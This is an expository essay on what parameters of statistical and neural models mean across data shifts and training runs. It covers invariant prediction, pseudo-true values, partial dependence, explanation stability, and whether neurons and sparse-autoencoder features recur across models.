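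| Change in deployment | c₂ only | c₂ and x |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| Average of c₁ rises by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Extra noise in x, with variance 16 | 2 | 5.5 |

In the second row, performance drops most for the model restricted to causes, because the change happens in a cause that the model can't see but the test partly reveals. Leaving out the test helps only when the test itself becomes unreliable. Since the extra noise shows up in the spread of x, Zuo and Wang propose a method that uses the unlabelled inputs in each new environment to decide whether to include x. It improved predictions in simulations and in two applications, though the gain was small in one of them, predicting income from census records.

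Defenders of invariance reply that the benchmarks are poor tests of it. Olawale Salaudeen and co-authors argued in 2025 that many of them favour ordinary training because the shortcuts it learns still work after the shift. A model that recognises cows by the grass they stand on will do well in every new environment where cows stand on grass. But in the coloured digits, the shortcut reverses. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) points out that averages over environments hide such failures, and recommends looking at the worst environment. Its results also give some support to ordinary training on broader data. Adding a training environment in which the colours were already reversed brought accuracy in the worst environment much closer to the rest, even for the baseline methods. The broader data did much of what the special penalties were meant to do, but only because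 it included cases where the shortcut failed.

Subbaswamy and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulated and real data: stable models limit the worst-case error, while unstable ones can be better on average. In Zuo and Wang's example, leaving out the laboratory test raises the error by 0.5 in normal conditions and lowers it by 3.5 if the test becomes as noisy as in the last row. If those are the only two possibilities, leaving out the test lowers the average error only when the chance of such a failure is above one in eight.

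## What a parameter value can tell us about the world

In Zuo and Wang's example, the best model under normal conditions gives the observed cause a coefficient of 1.5, although the cause's true effect is 1. The extra 0.5 cancels part of the laboratory test's contribution to the prediction, because the test result also depends on the observed cause. This is not a problem for prediction under those conditions, but a scientist who interprets the coefficient as the strength of the cause will overstate it by half, and more data of the same kind will not correct the error.

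Philosophers, statisticians and economists disagree about what a learned parameter value can represent. Some think that, in a neural network, only the whole model represents anything.

### Models built part by part

Freiesleben and colleagues describe a scientific tradition in which every part of a model stands for something, a property they call elementwise representationality. Variables represent components of the world, mathematical relations represent dependencies between those components, and parameters represent properties of the dependencies. In Newton's law of gravitation, for example, the masses and the distance are physical quantities, and the gravitational constant gives the strength of the attraction.

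Models of this kind get their meaning from how people build them. A scientist uses background knowledge to choose a few variables, allows only a narrow class of relations between them, and interprets or removes any part left over. Laura's regression of maths grades on Portuguese grades, with a slope of 0.77 (95% interval 0.63 to 0.91), is an example.

Her neural network cuts the mean squared error on test students from 16.0 to 8.9, which means a typical error of three grade points instead of four, but none of its weights has a meaning like the slope's. The difference between these errors is a poor measure of how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable model, because the line uses one input, while the network uses every attribute in the records, including age and parents' education. A linear regression on the same attributes would have an interpretable coefficient for each of them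 and might achieve much of the same improvement.

Some researchers hope that close study will show that individual parts of a network have meaning. Freiesleben and colleagues doubt this because ordinary training does nothing to make single parts meaningful, and dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, discourages a network from relying on any one unit. A later section covers the evidence on neurons.

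Even the simple reading of Laura's slope, as the difference in maths grade per point of Portuguese grade, holds only if that difference is the same all along the scale, because otherwise it isn't a single number.

### A straight line as a summary

If the relation is curved, the sandwich formula still gives a correct standard error for the fitted slope. The statistician David Freedman asked why anyone who applies statistics should care about the precision of an estimate of the wrong parameter. Buja and colleagues reply that the parameter is not wrong but needs another interpretation. Take every pair of data points, calculate the slope of the line that joins them, and average these slopes, giving more weight to pairs that are far apart:

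slope = Σ w b, where b = (y − y′)/(x − x′) and w is proportional to (x − x′)².

The weights add up to one. For the points on y = x² at 0, 1/2 and 1, the three pairs have slopes of 1/2, 3/2 and 1. The points in the last pair are twice as far apart in x as those in the others, so its slope counts four times as much, and the weighted average is (1/2 + 3/2 + 4 × 1)/6 = 1. Least squares gives the same slope. The identity follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any data.

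With several inputs, the analyst first subtracts from each input its linear prediction from the others. The coefficient of 4.6 for vacant buildings in the Los Angeles data then means that, when two census tracts are compared, the one with higher adjusted vacancy has an average of 4.6 more homeless people for each percentage point of difference. The textbook interpretation compares tracts that are identical in everything except vacancy, and such tracts may not exist.

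An average slope can still hide how y depends on x, as the zero slope of y = x² between −1 and 1 does. Buja and colleagues accept this, and in their second paper they separate whether a slope is defined, which it is for almost any population, from whether it is informative, which the analyst has to judge. Pairs of extreme cases also dominate the average, so a user who cares about typical cases may want a differently weighted one.

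### Acting on a pseudo-true value

People often fit a model to learn something other than the best linear summary, such as the average effect of a policy. In *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026) conclude that a decision-maker is justified in treating the pseudo-true value as the quantity of interest only in special cases.

Some models imply more equations than they have parameters, so the data can contradict the model. For example, suppose an economist has three equally informative ways to estimate what a training course adds to hourly pay. All three would give the average effect if the course helped everyone equally. But the course helps some people more than others, and with unlimited data the three methods give $2, $4 and $6. With equal weights, the pseudo-true value is $4, because it minimises the sum of the squared gaps between the parameter and the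 three results. But the true average effect could be anything, because the data don't rule out that all three results are far too high.

Andrews and colleagues describe beliefs that would make a person sure that θ equals the pseudo-true value, here $4. The person starts with probabilities for θ and for the model's errors, then updates them. Andrews and colleagues assume that the probability of a set of errors depends on its overall size and not on its direction. Under this assumption, the person becomes certain of the pseudo-true value if they expected almost no misspecification and considered large errors far less likely than small ones. Given $2, $4 and $6, such a person concludes that the errors are as small as the data allow, which puts θ at $4.

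This certainty disappears if the same person gives even a tiny probability to a second view, in which errors of any size can occur. The first view makes the disagreement between $2 and $6 nearly impossible, so observing it shifts most of the probability to the second view, which leaves θ uncertain. The certainty also disappears if large errors are only moderately less likely than small ones. Andrews and colleagues find it implausible in many economic applications that misspecification is negligible.

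Their argument is a stronger reason to be less certain about a parameter value than to reject it. In one of their examples, a government sets a subsidy that should equal the average effect, and the loss grows with the square of the error. The best subsidy in that case is the pseudo-true value, however large the expected misspecification, because errors in either direction are equally likely.

They therefore propose an interval centred on the pseudo-true value:

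pseudo-true value ± t × σ × √(J/(k − p)).

J is the smallest achievable sum of squared gaps, k is the number of equations, p is the number of parameters, and σ depends on how precisely the equations determine the quantity of interest. The multiplier t comes from the t-distribution with k − p degrees of freedom. In the example, J = 4 + 0 + 4 = 8, k − p = 2, σ = 1/√3 and t = 4.30, so the 95% interval runs from −$0.97 to $8.97. If the three results had been $3.90, $4.00 and $4.10, the interval would have run from $3.75 to $4.25. Neither interval reflects sampling error, because the data are unlimited.

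A more familiar approach sets a limit on the total misspecification and reports every θ within that limit. Oddly, its range shrinks as the evidence against the model grows. If the squared gaps can total at most 9, the widely spread results give a range of $3.42 to $4.58, and the close ones give $2.27 to $5.73. The interval that Andrews and colleagues propose does not shrink in this way.

Its guarantee is unusual, however, because the interval contains the truth 95% of the time on average over the person's own prior beliefs, provided that the direction of the errors does not matter in those beliefs. Real misspecification often has a direction. Andrews and colleagues use extrapolation from a logistic regression as an example, and a simpler case shows the difficulty. Suppose we fit a line to y = x² at the eleven inputs 0, 0.1, ..., 1 and extend it to x = 2. With eleven equations and two parameters,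 the formula gives an interval from 1.53 to 2.17, but the true value is 4. The formula uses the small misfit between 0 and 1 to estimate the error at 2, but the curve keeps bending the same way, so the error grows.

A least-squares slope like Laura's is usually estimated from as many equations as there are coefficients. All the equations can then be satisfied at once, so the formula gives no interval.

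### Reading the whole model

Freiesleben and colleagues suggest interpreting the function that the network computes rather than its individual weights, an approach they call holistic representationality. The loss determines what this function approximates. Under squared loss, the best possible model gives the average output for each input, E[Y|X]. Under absolute loss it gives the median, and for a classifier trained with the usual logarithmic loss it gives the probabilities P(Y|X). These are all properties of the population, which a well-trained network approximates. Parameter symmetries do not affect this interpretation, because they leave the function unchanged.

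To answer a question about the world, a scientist needs what Freiesleben and colleagues call a property descriptor. This is a calculation on the whole model that would give the exact answer if the model were the best possible, and gives nearly the right answer if the model is close to that. Laura wants to know the average maths grade of students with a given Portuguese grade. Her network m uses all the attributes, so she averages over the others:

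g(p) = E[m(X) | Portuguese grade = p].

The conditional partial dependence at p, written g(p), is the network's average prediction for students with a Portuguese grade of p, taken over their other attributes. If the network predicts a maths grade of 11 for 60% of the students with a Portuguese grade of 12, and 13 for the other 40%, then g(12) = 11.8. For a perfect network, g(p) equals E[Y | Portuguese grade = p], because the average of the subgroup averages, weighted by subgroup size, is the average of the whole group.

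Laura has few students at each grade, so she adds six copies of her data, each with every Portuguese grade shifted up or down by one, two or three points. She justifies this by her belief that grades are noisy. The resulting curve rises mainly between Portuguese grades of 8 and 17. She judges its precision by how much it would vary with other training data and with other students to average over. The training data contributes most of the uncertainty. Her intervals assume that the learning procedure gives the best possible model on average, which nobody can test.

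Averaging the real maths grades of the students with a 12 in Portuguese would estimate the same quantity without a network. Freiesleben and colleagues advise against using a network where other methods are more reliable. They recommend one where inputs are plentiful but outputs are scarce, so that the network can estimate the missing outputs.

Conditional partial dependence also depends on the training distribution. Suppose a network has learned the crop law perfectly and adds rainfall x₁ and soil quality x₂. Its conditional partial dependence on rainfall still has a slope of 1.8 at the site where wet fields have good soil and 0.5 at the site where they have poor soil, just like the one-input regressions. The slopes differ even though the network is the same, because the descriptor combines the network with the local relation between rain and soil. Descriptors therefore still depend on the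 population, even though they don't depend on how a network's weights are arranged.

### Evidence for the link

A number can have a clear meaning inside a model without being evidence about the world. The economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were the same kind. The board ended up segregated. The 30% represents a preference about neighbours, but Schelling chose that value, and at the time nobody had evidence that such preferences had segregated any real city.

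Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, calls this gap link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon. Sullivan argues that link uncertainty limits what we can understand from a neural network much more than the network's opacity does. Two equally opaque networks illustrate the argument. One detects melanoma in pictures of skin, and dermatologists already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is connected with cancer. The other guesses sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Given five pictures of each person, it picked out the gay member of a pair 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but many of the features it used reflected grooming and how people pose for such pictures.

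The contrast is persuasive about the second network. The case for the first is weaker than it seems, because evidence that moles indicate cancer does not show that a given network uses the mole. The skin-cancer network that relied on doctors' ink marks made too little use of the mole, or none, and finding that out required learning something about the network. Sullivan allows for this by requiring some high-level knowledge of how a model works, for instance from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect the output. Sullivan also compares a network to a routine for computing factorials, which people can use without knowing its hidden details. Other philosophers object that everyone knows what a factorial is, but nobody has a short description of the function a network computes.

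Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, agrees that something is missing, but argues that data already connect a trained network to the world and that we lack knowledge of the causal mechanisms behind the dependencies it has found. Jensen calls this mechanism uncertainty. This seems to describe the dating-site network better, since its accuracy shows that the photographs carry information about orientation, but we don't know why they do. Schelling, by contrast, had a mechanism but no data. Sullivan, in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, a reply to Michael Tamir and Elay Shech, also notes that data drive machine learning models, whereas theories or hypotheses drive more traditional ones.

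### When a coefficient is a causal effect

A coefficient can stay the same in every environment without being a causal effect, so the reasoning behind invariant causal prediction can't be reversed. For example, if wet fields had good soil to the same degree at every site, the slope of yield on rainfall would be 1.8 at all of them, while the effect of adding water would still be 1.

Comparing environments can distinguish a causal relationship from a correlation only if the environments include changes that would expose the difference. Suppose Laura predicts maths grades from Portuguese grades and finds a slope of 0.77 in each of ten countries. Some schools then give extra Portuguese lessons to randomly chosen students, whose Portuguese grades rise by two points while their maths grades stay the same. Her line wrongly predicts a gain of 1.54 points in maths, even though its slope was the same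 in all ten countries. The test still assumes that the lessons affect maths only through Portuguese, which would be false if a tutor also helped with maths homework. Freiesleben and colleagues stress that learning a causal model requires interventional data, strong untestable assumptions, or both.

A coefficient that changes between populations can still reflect a causal relationship. If x causes y according to y = x², the slope of a fitted line can differ between populations with different distributions of x, because the effect of a small change in x depends on the value of x.

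Under the right assumptions, an ordinary network can help to estimate a causal effect. In the crop example, averaging the network's predictions over the soils of all fields, whatever their rainfall, gives x₁ + E[x₂] = x₁. The slope is 1 at both sites, which is the effect of adding water. Freiesleben and colleagues note that this average, the ordinary partial dependence, gives the causal effect if the network is accurate enough and the inputs meet the backdoor criterion. Roughly, the other inputs must account for every common cause of rainfall and yield, and rainfall must not affect any of those inputs.

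Elsewhere, Freiesleben and colleagues warn scientists against this kind of averaging because it uses unrealistic cases. If wet fields tend to have good soil, very wet fields with very poor soil are rare, so the network's predictions for them rest on few examples. A decision about irrigation still calls for this averaging, even though the data support it less well.

### What retraining does to an explanation

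A bank tells an applicant that low income was the main reason for refusing a loan. The applicant finds a better-paid job and applies again, but the bank has meanwhile retrained its model on newer data, and now the credit score matters most. Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, use a case like this to motivate an analysis of how far parameters and explanations can move. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters before and after the update, they prove that

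‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ ≤ √(L d / γ) + C.

Here d is the distance between the datasets, calculated by pairing each old example with a new one so that the total distance within pairs is as small as possible. L measures how sharply the first model responds to changes in its inputs, γ is the strength of weight decay, and C is a constant that depends on the problem. The idea is that a small change in the data can raise the loss at θ₁ only slightly, while weight decay makes the loss curve upwards in every direction, so a better minimum cannot be far away. If C stays fixed, halving the bound requires either quadrupling γ or reducing d to a quarter of its value.

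Meyer and colleagues then treat the gradient of the model's output with respect to its inputs as the explanation. They show that this gradient changes on average by at most ‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ times a second constant, which measures how strongly the gradient depends on the parameters. For a network with one hidden layer, the upper bound on this constant is lower when the weights are small and the activation function is smooth.

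The proof assumes that each dataset leads to a single minimum, which parameter symmetries rule out for most networks trained from scratch. The assumption is more reasonable for fine-tuning that starts at θ₁, which fits the later results of Kwok and colleagues on image networks. The distance d also compares only inputs, so if every label changed and the inputs stayed the same, d would be zero and C would have to account for all of the change in the parameters.

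In one experiment, networks with five layers predicted from health and economic figures whether a country's life expectancy was above the global median. Meyer and colleagues trained a first network on data from before 2012 and a second one on all years:

| How the second network was trained | Distance between parameters | Average change in gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, weight decay 0.001 | 1.53 | 0.122 |
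| From scratch, weight decay 0.001 | 3.50 | 0.150 |
| From scratch, smoother activation function | 1.97 | 0.076 |
| From scratch, weight decay 0.01 | 1.79 | 0.003 |

Training from scratch put the parameters more than twice as far apart as fine-tuning did but changed the explanations only a little more, although the first networks in the two settings also trained for different lengths of time. The last two rows have similar distances but very different changes in gradients. The distance between parameters is therefore a poor guide to how much an explanation will change. Some of the drop in the last row may reflect smaller gradients, since weight decay shrinks the weights.

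Applicants usually receive a short list of reasons instead of a gradient. After training from scratch with a weight decay of 0.001, the two networks had the same five most important inputs, with the same signs, in only 3% of cases. The figures were 6% for LIME and 5% for SHAP, two popular methods, and 90% for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many slightly altered copies of the input. SmoothGrad's stability does not make it more accurate, because a method that listed the same five inputs for every country would score 100%.

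Meyer and colleagues advise developers to use as much weight decay and as smooth an activation function as accuracy allows. This helps loan applicants, who need advice that stays valid. But stability produced this way gives a scientist only weak evidence about the world, just as a penalty can make the two thermometer weights equal when nothing in the records supports equal weights.

### What has to be stated with a value

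A parameter that never changed with the data would carry no information about the world, so sensitivity to the data is not a fault in itself. The average height of a country's people depends on who lives there, but it is still meaningful. Likewise, the rainfall slopes of 1.8 and 0.5 each correctly describe one site, and it would be a mistake to report either without naming its site.

We can often correct for the effect of the learning setup too. If a penalty has shrunk a slope, we can work back from the fitted value to the true one, but only if we know the penalty and the variance of the inputs.

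Dependence on the seed is harder to repair. In the thermometer example, the seed alone determined the difference between the two weights. Stating the seed along with the difference makes the statement exact, but the statement is still not about electricity. If the town had used 8 megawatts per degree instead of 4, the sum of the weights would have doubled and the difference would have stayed the same, so only the sum carries information about the town. Each weight combines the effects of the town and the seed. We can separate these effects when there are two weights with known initial values, but no one knows how to do this for a large network.

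From her slope, Laura can say that among students in these Portuguese schools, maths grades differ by about 0.77 points for each point of difference in Portuguese, as a weighted average over pairs of students. For the network, she can report the conditional partial dependence and how much it varies over retrained models, which is close to what Žliobaitė's measurement stability requires. In the calculation by Freiesleben and colleagues, the intervals are narrow for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17, but outside that range they are so wide that the true average could be far from the curve.

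## Whether neurons and features recur from one training run to the next

Laura treats her network as a single function, but researchers in mechanistic interpretability take a trained network apart and try to work out what each piece computes. Suppose they find a piece of a language model that detects medical text. If other training runs produce the same piece, the finding applies to such models in general, just as dissecting one frog tells us about other frogs. Otherwise, it describes only one set of weights and may be out of date as soon as the developer retrains the model.

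Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) explain in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* why it matters whether neurons and features recur across models. If the same ones form in most models, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of them and consult it for each new model. If every model has different ones, it makes more sense to develop automated tools than to spend months studying one model by hand.

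### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A neuron is one hidden unit of a network, and its activation is the output of its nonlinear function for a given input. In language models, "neuron" usually means a unit in the feed-forward layers, which alternate with the attention layers.

Many researchers stopped using individual neurons as the unit of analysis because a single neuron often seems to respond to unrelated things. Freiesleben and colleagues show a unit in an image classifier that responds to cat heads, car bodies and bees. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons. On this view, the meaningful unit is a direction in activation space, which specifies the proportions in which neurons are active together. Such a direction is called a feature if it corresponds to a recognisable property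 of the input, such as legal language.

However, a direction may not be enough to identify a concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steers a language model towards any of four tasks, depending on how much of the vector one adds to the activations.

To find features, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of the first. Let h be the list of activations at one layer for one token. The autoencoder computes

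z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Training makes ‖h − ĥ‖² small while keeping most entries of z at zero. Each entry of z is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. A person or another language model labels each feature after reading the texts on which it is active. The autoencoder is itself a neural network, so it has its own random seed.

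### Matching the parts of two networks

The order of units is arbitrary, so neuron 7 in one run has no special connection with neuron 7 in another. Activation matching finds counterparts from the correlation, over the same text, between neuron i in one network and neuron j in the other,

ρ = E[(aᵢ − μᵢ)(aⱼ − μⱼ)] / (σᵢσⱼ),

where a is a neuron's activation, μ its average and σ its standard deviation. The best match for neuron i is the j with the highest ρ.

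Among tens of thousands of candidate neurons, some correlate fairly well by chance. Gurnee and colleagues therefore mix the neurons of each layer at random, find the highest correlation with any of these mixtures, and subtract it from the correlation with the best-matching neuron. They average this difference over the other models and call the result the excess correlation. If a neuron's best matches average 0.8 and its best random mixtures average 0.2, its excess correlation is 0.6.

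Correlation doesn't measure how a neuron's activation affects the rest of the network. Two neurons may be active on exactly the same words, while one raises the probability of some next word and the other lowers it. One-to-one matching also misses features that one run represents with a single neuron and another with several. If one run has a neuron for cars and another has four neurons for four equally common kinds of car, the correlation between the general neuron and each specific one is only about 0.5, although the second network detects cars just as well.

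If two autoencoders were trained on the same network, researchers can instead compare their features' directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. This measure requires no text, but it doesn't account for which inputs activate the features.

Other measures compare whole layers. Let K be a table with an entry for every pair of inputs, equal to the dot product of the layer's activations on those two inputs, after subtracting each neuron's average. Inputs that the layer treats alike have large entries. If L is the same table for another network, centred kernel alignment is

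CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

which equals 1 when the two tables are proportional. (The angular CKA in Kwok and colleagues' experiments is the angle whose cosine is this number.) The tables don't change if the activations rotate, so CKA cannot detect whether individual neurons recur:

| | Run A, neuron 1 | Run A, neuron 2 | Run B, neuron 1 | Run B, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of a cat | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
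| Picture of a car | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |

The two runs' representations have a centered kernel alignment (CKA) of 1. In run A, one neuron responds to cats and another to cars, but in run B both neurons respond to both.

### GPT-2 neurons across five seeds

Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies of GPT-2 at each of two sizes, using 100 million tokens of text. The copies of each size differed only in their seeds. They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, and acknowledged that this threshold has no principled basis. In the medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) passed. The share was also 1.3% in Pythia-160M but 4.2% in the small GPT-2.

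Recurrence may decline as models grow, but the evidence is thin, since Pythia-160M is close in size to GPT-2 small but has the same share of recurring neurons as GPT-2 medium. In each comparison, the models had the same architecture and training data, which Gurnee and colleagues chose as the most favourable conditions for finding matches.

The neurons that recurred usually had clear interpretations. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, there was a neuron that responded most to the letter by itself and somewhat less to words that began with it. Others responded to medical abstracts, to places in Canada, or to any token that followed a comma. The recurring neurons were inactive on most tokens and strongly active on a few, while the activations of the other neurons roughly followed a bell curve.

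Broader patterns recurred much more reliably than individual neurons. In all five medium-sized models, neurons that raise the probability of a related group of words, such as years, became more common from about the middle layer onwards. Near the very end of the network, neurons that lower the probability of such groups became much more common instead. Gurnee and colleagues found largely the same pattern in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A description of the kinds of neuron in a layer may therefore hold for other training runs even if most of that layer's neurons have no counterpart in them.

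### One network, two autoencoders

Some researchers hoped that autoencoders would list every feature in a model, which might let them verify that the model would never lie. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that this hope assumes there is a single correct list. To test the assumption, they trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the autoencoders' initial weights differed.

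An algorithm then paired the features one to one to maximize their average similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. Such a cosine is very unlikely to arise by chance, because in the layer's 768-dimensional space the closest of 32,768 random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.15.

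Only 42% of the features were shared. Even among nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Larger autoencoders, with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their features. Longer training and an older design that penalises the total activation, instead of keeping a fixed number of the strongest features, both increased the overlap.

Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to "the" and other words common in legal language, and a short description of it predicted well when it would be active. The feature paired with it in the other autoencoder responded to punctuation and short linking words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up the activations, but that its features should not be taken as a complete list of those the model uses.

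Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the comparison with 96 autoencoders of 16,384 features each, trained on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, which fits their finding that smaller autoencoders overlap more, although the model and the matching rule also differ. The average combines many features that reappeared in nearly every autoencoder with a smaller group that reappeared in almost none.

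Removing the stable features harmed GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features tended to respond to the surface form of the text. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of their automatically generated descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

However, the unstable features from different autoencoders spanned nearly the same subspace, which suggests that the autoencoders had learned different axes for it. A three-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose one autoencoder learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Each set consists of three perpendicular directions that together can describe every point in the space. But no cosine between the sets exceeds 0.67, so no feature would count as recurring under a threshold of 0.7.

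Each study kept its language model fixed, so the shared fraction measures how consistently the method for finding features gives the same results. Features found in two separately trained language models could differ because of the method alone, even if the models had learned the same things.

### Whether a circuit has only one explanation

A circuit is a set of neurons and connections that produces a particular behaviour. Before asking whether a circuit recurs in another run, it helps to know whether the behaviour has only one explanation in the first run. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

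They first searched for subnetworks that reproduced the network's output without error, and found many, each of which allowed several interpretations. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that changed under interventions just as the steps of each algorithm would. They found that the network implemented both algorithms perfectly, each in several places.

Part of the ambiguity comes from choosing which activations count as "true". If a neuron outputs a + b, a cut-off of 0.5 makes it compute "a or b", while a cut-off of 1.5 makes it compute "a and b". Méloux and colleagues accepted an interpretation only if it was consistent with the calculation from one layer to the next, and several still met this requirement. They leave open whether having several interpretations matters. Any explanation that works may be enough for an engineer who wants to predict or change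 a network's behaviour, but the ambiguity is a problem for someone who wants to know how the network actually computes the answer.

Language models have similar redundancy. Goodfire, an interpretability company, showed that when Qwen3-32B answers "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, removing 18 related neurons makes it answer "Simba" instead. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examined how many neurons such a change requires, using smaller models and two-step questions. To answer "Scar", for example, a model must first work out that the film's main character is Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of them, overwriting the activations in each subset with those from the simpler question about the main character.

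| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons flip the answer | Fewest neurons that flip "Scar" to "Simba" | Flipped questions where two separate groups each suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 4 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 | 7 of 8 |

Here an answer counts as flipped if the model scores the intermediate answer higher than the final one. Twelve random neurons never flipped an answer. Separate groups of neurons that could each flip the answer were more common when the model had been less confident in it, though Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

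This redundancy makes it harder to compare training runs. Two researchers could study the same model and correctly report circuits with no neurons in common. If they had studied different runs, they might have concluded that the runs worked differently.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that a group of neurons can pass the usual tests without carrying the information being tested for. Setting 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero reduced the model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, and doing so had a similar effect on new questions. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model's preference for the right answer therefore depended on these neurons, even though their activations didn't indicate which city was correct.

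### Do larger models converge?

In 2020 Chris Olah and co-authors proposed that the same features and circuits form in many different models. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and co-authors made a related proposal about whole representations, the Platonic representation hypothesis. They argued that as models grow, they become more alike in which inputs they represent as similar, even if one model is trained on pictures and another on text, because all of them model the same world.

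Lee and Kondor extended their theorem about models with identical outputs to models whose outputs nearly agree. The last hidden layers of such models must be approximately related by a linear map, with an error that depends on the final layer's weights. They also trained detectors for unsafe content on the activations of Qwen-7B and transferred them to Mistral-7B, a model from another company, without any labelled examples for Mistral. Both models must therefore contain much of the same information in a form that a simple map can translate. But such a map may mix all the neurons together, so a successful transfer does not show that any single neuron recurs.

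The theorem also covers only the last layer, and earlier layers have more freedom. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained small language models on artificial data and then on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. One model started with formal logic and another with brackets and similar patterns. By the end, the two predicted held-out text equally well, and very slightly better than a baseline model that had started from random weights. But the middle layers of the model that started with logic were less similar to the baseline's, as measured by CKA.

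Critics of such comparisons argue that similarity between representations is a poor guide to similarity between functions. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, derive the reason for networks with one hidden layer. They use a table like K but without subtracting averages. It is a sum with one term per neuron,

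K = Σ vⱼvⱼᵀ,

where vⱼ lists neuron j's activations on all the inputs. The outgoing weights do not appear in this formula, so a neuron can dominate the table even if it has no effect on the output.

Suppose a network detects animals with a single neuron, whose activation is 1 for a cat, 1 for a dog and 0 for a car. The table's entry is 1 for cat and dog, and 0 for dog and car. A second neuron is then added, with an activation of 0 for the cat and 10 for the dog and the car. Its outgoing weight is zero, so the network's output stays the same for every input. But the entry for dog and car rises to 100, while the entry for cat and dog stays at 1. Judging by the table, the network now treats dogs as far more like cars than like cats.

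Theiss and colleagues prove that the parameter symmetries they consider can change the hidden activations only by adding, duplicating or rescaling neurons, or by undoing one of these changes. In networks that compute "exclusive or", such changes were enough to make the tables of two networks with exactly the same function almost uncorrelated. Networks with different functions could also have nearly matching tables. The more spare neurons a network has, the more its hidden activations can vary without changing its function.

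They also prove that, under certain conditions, the freedom disappears if the network has the smallest weights that can produce its function. Each neuron then counts in the table according to its contribution to the output. Weight decay pushes training toward such small weights, and would shrink the useless neuron in the example to nothing. Similarity measures may therefore be more trustworthy for networks trained with strong weight decay, but nobody has proved a comparable result for deep language models.

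Much of the disagreement comes from comparing networks at different levels. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four ways two networks can be alike: they can give the same outputs, follow the same steps, contain the same information, or have individual parts that serve the same functions. The evidence for convergence mostly concerns outputs and information, while the GPT-2 study measured individual parts.

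### The return to neurons in 2026

In late 2026, several groups challenged the view that neurons mix unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata stresses that the percentages depend on what counts as "one thing".

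Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing to growth during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily mistake it for an arbitrary mixture. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, an older image classifier, with newer architectural improvements. After retraining, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none.

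In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, and the neuron makes the word "John" more likely in both cases. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, because a neuron could contribute unrelated concepts on different inputs without ever contributing them together.

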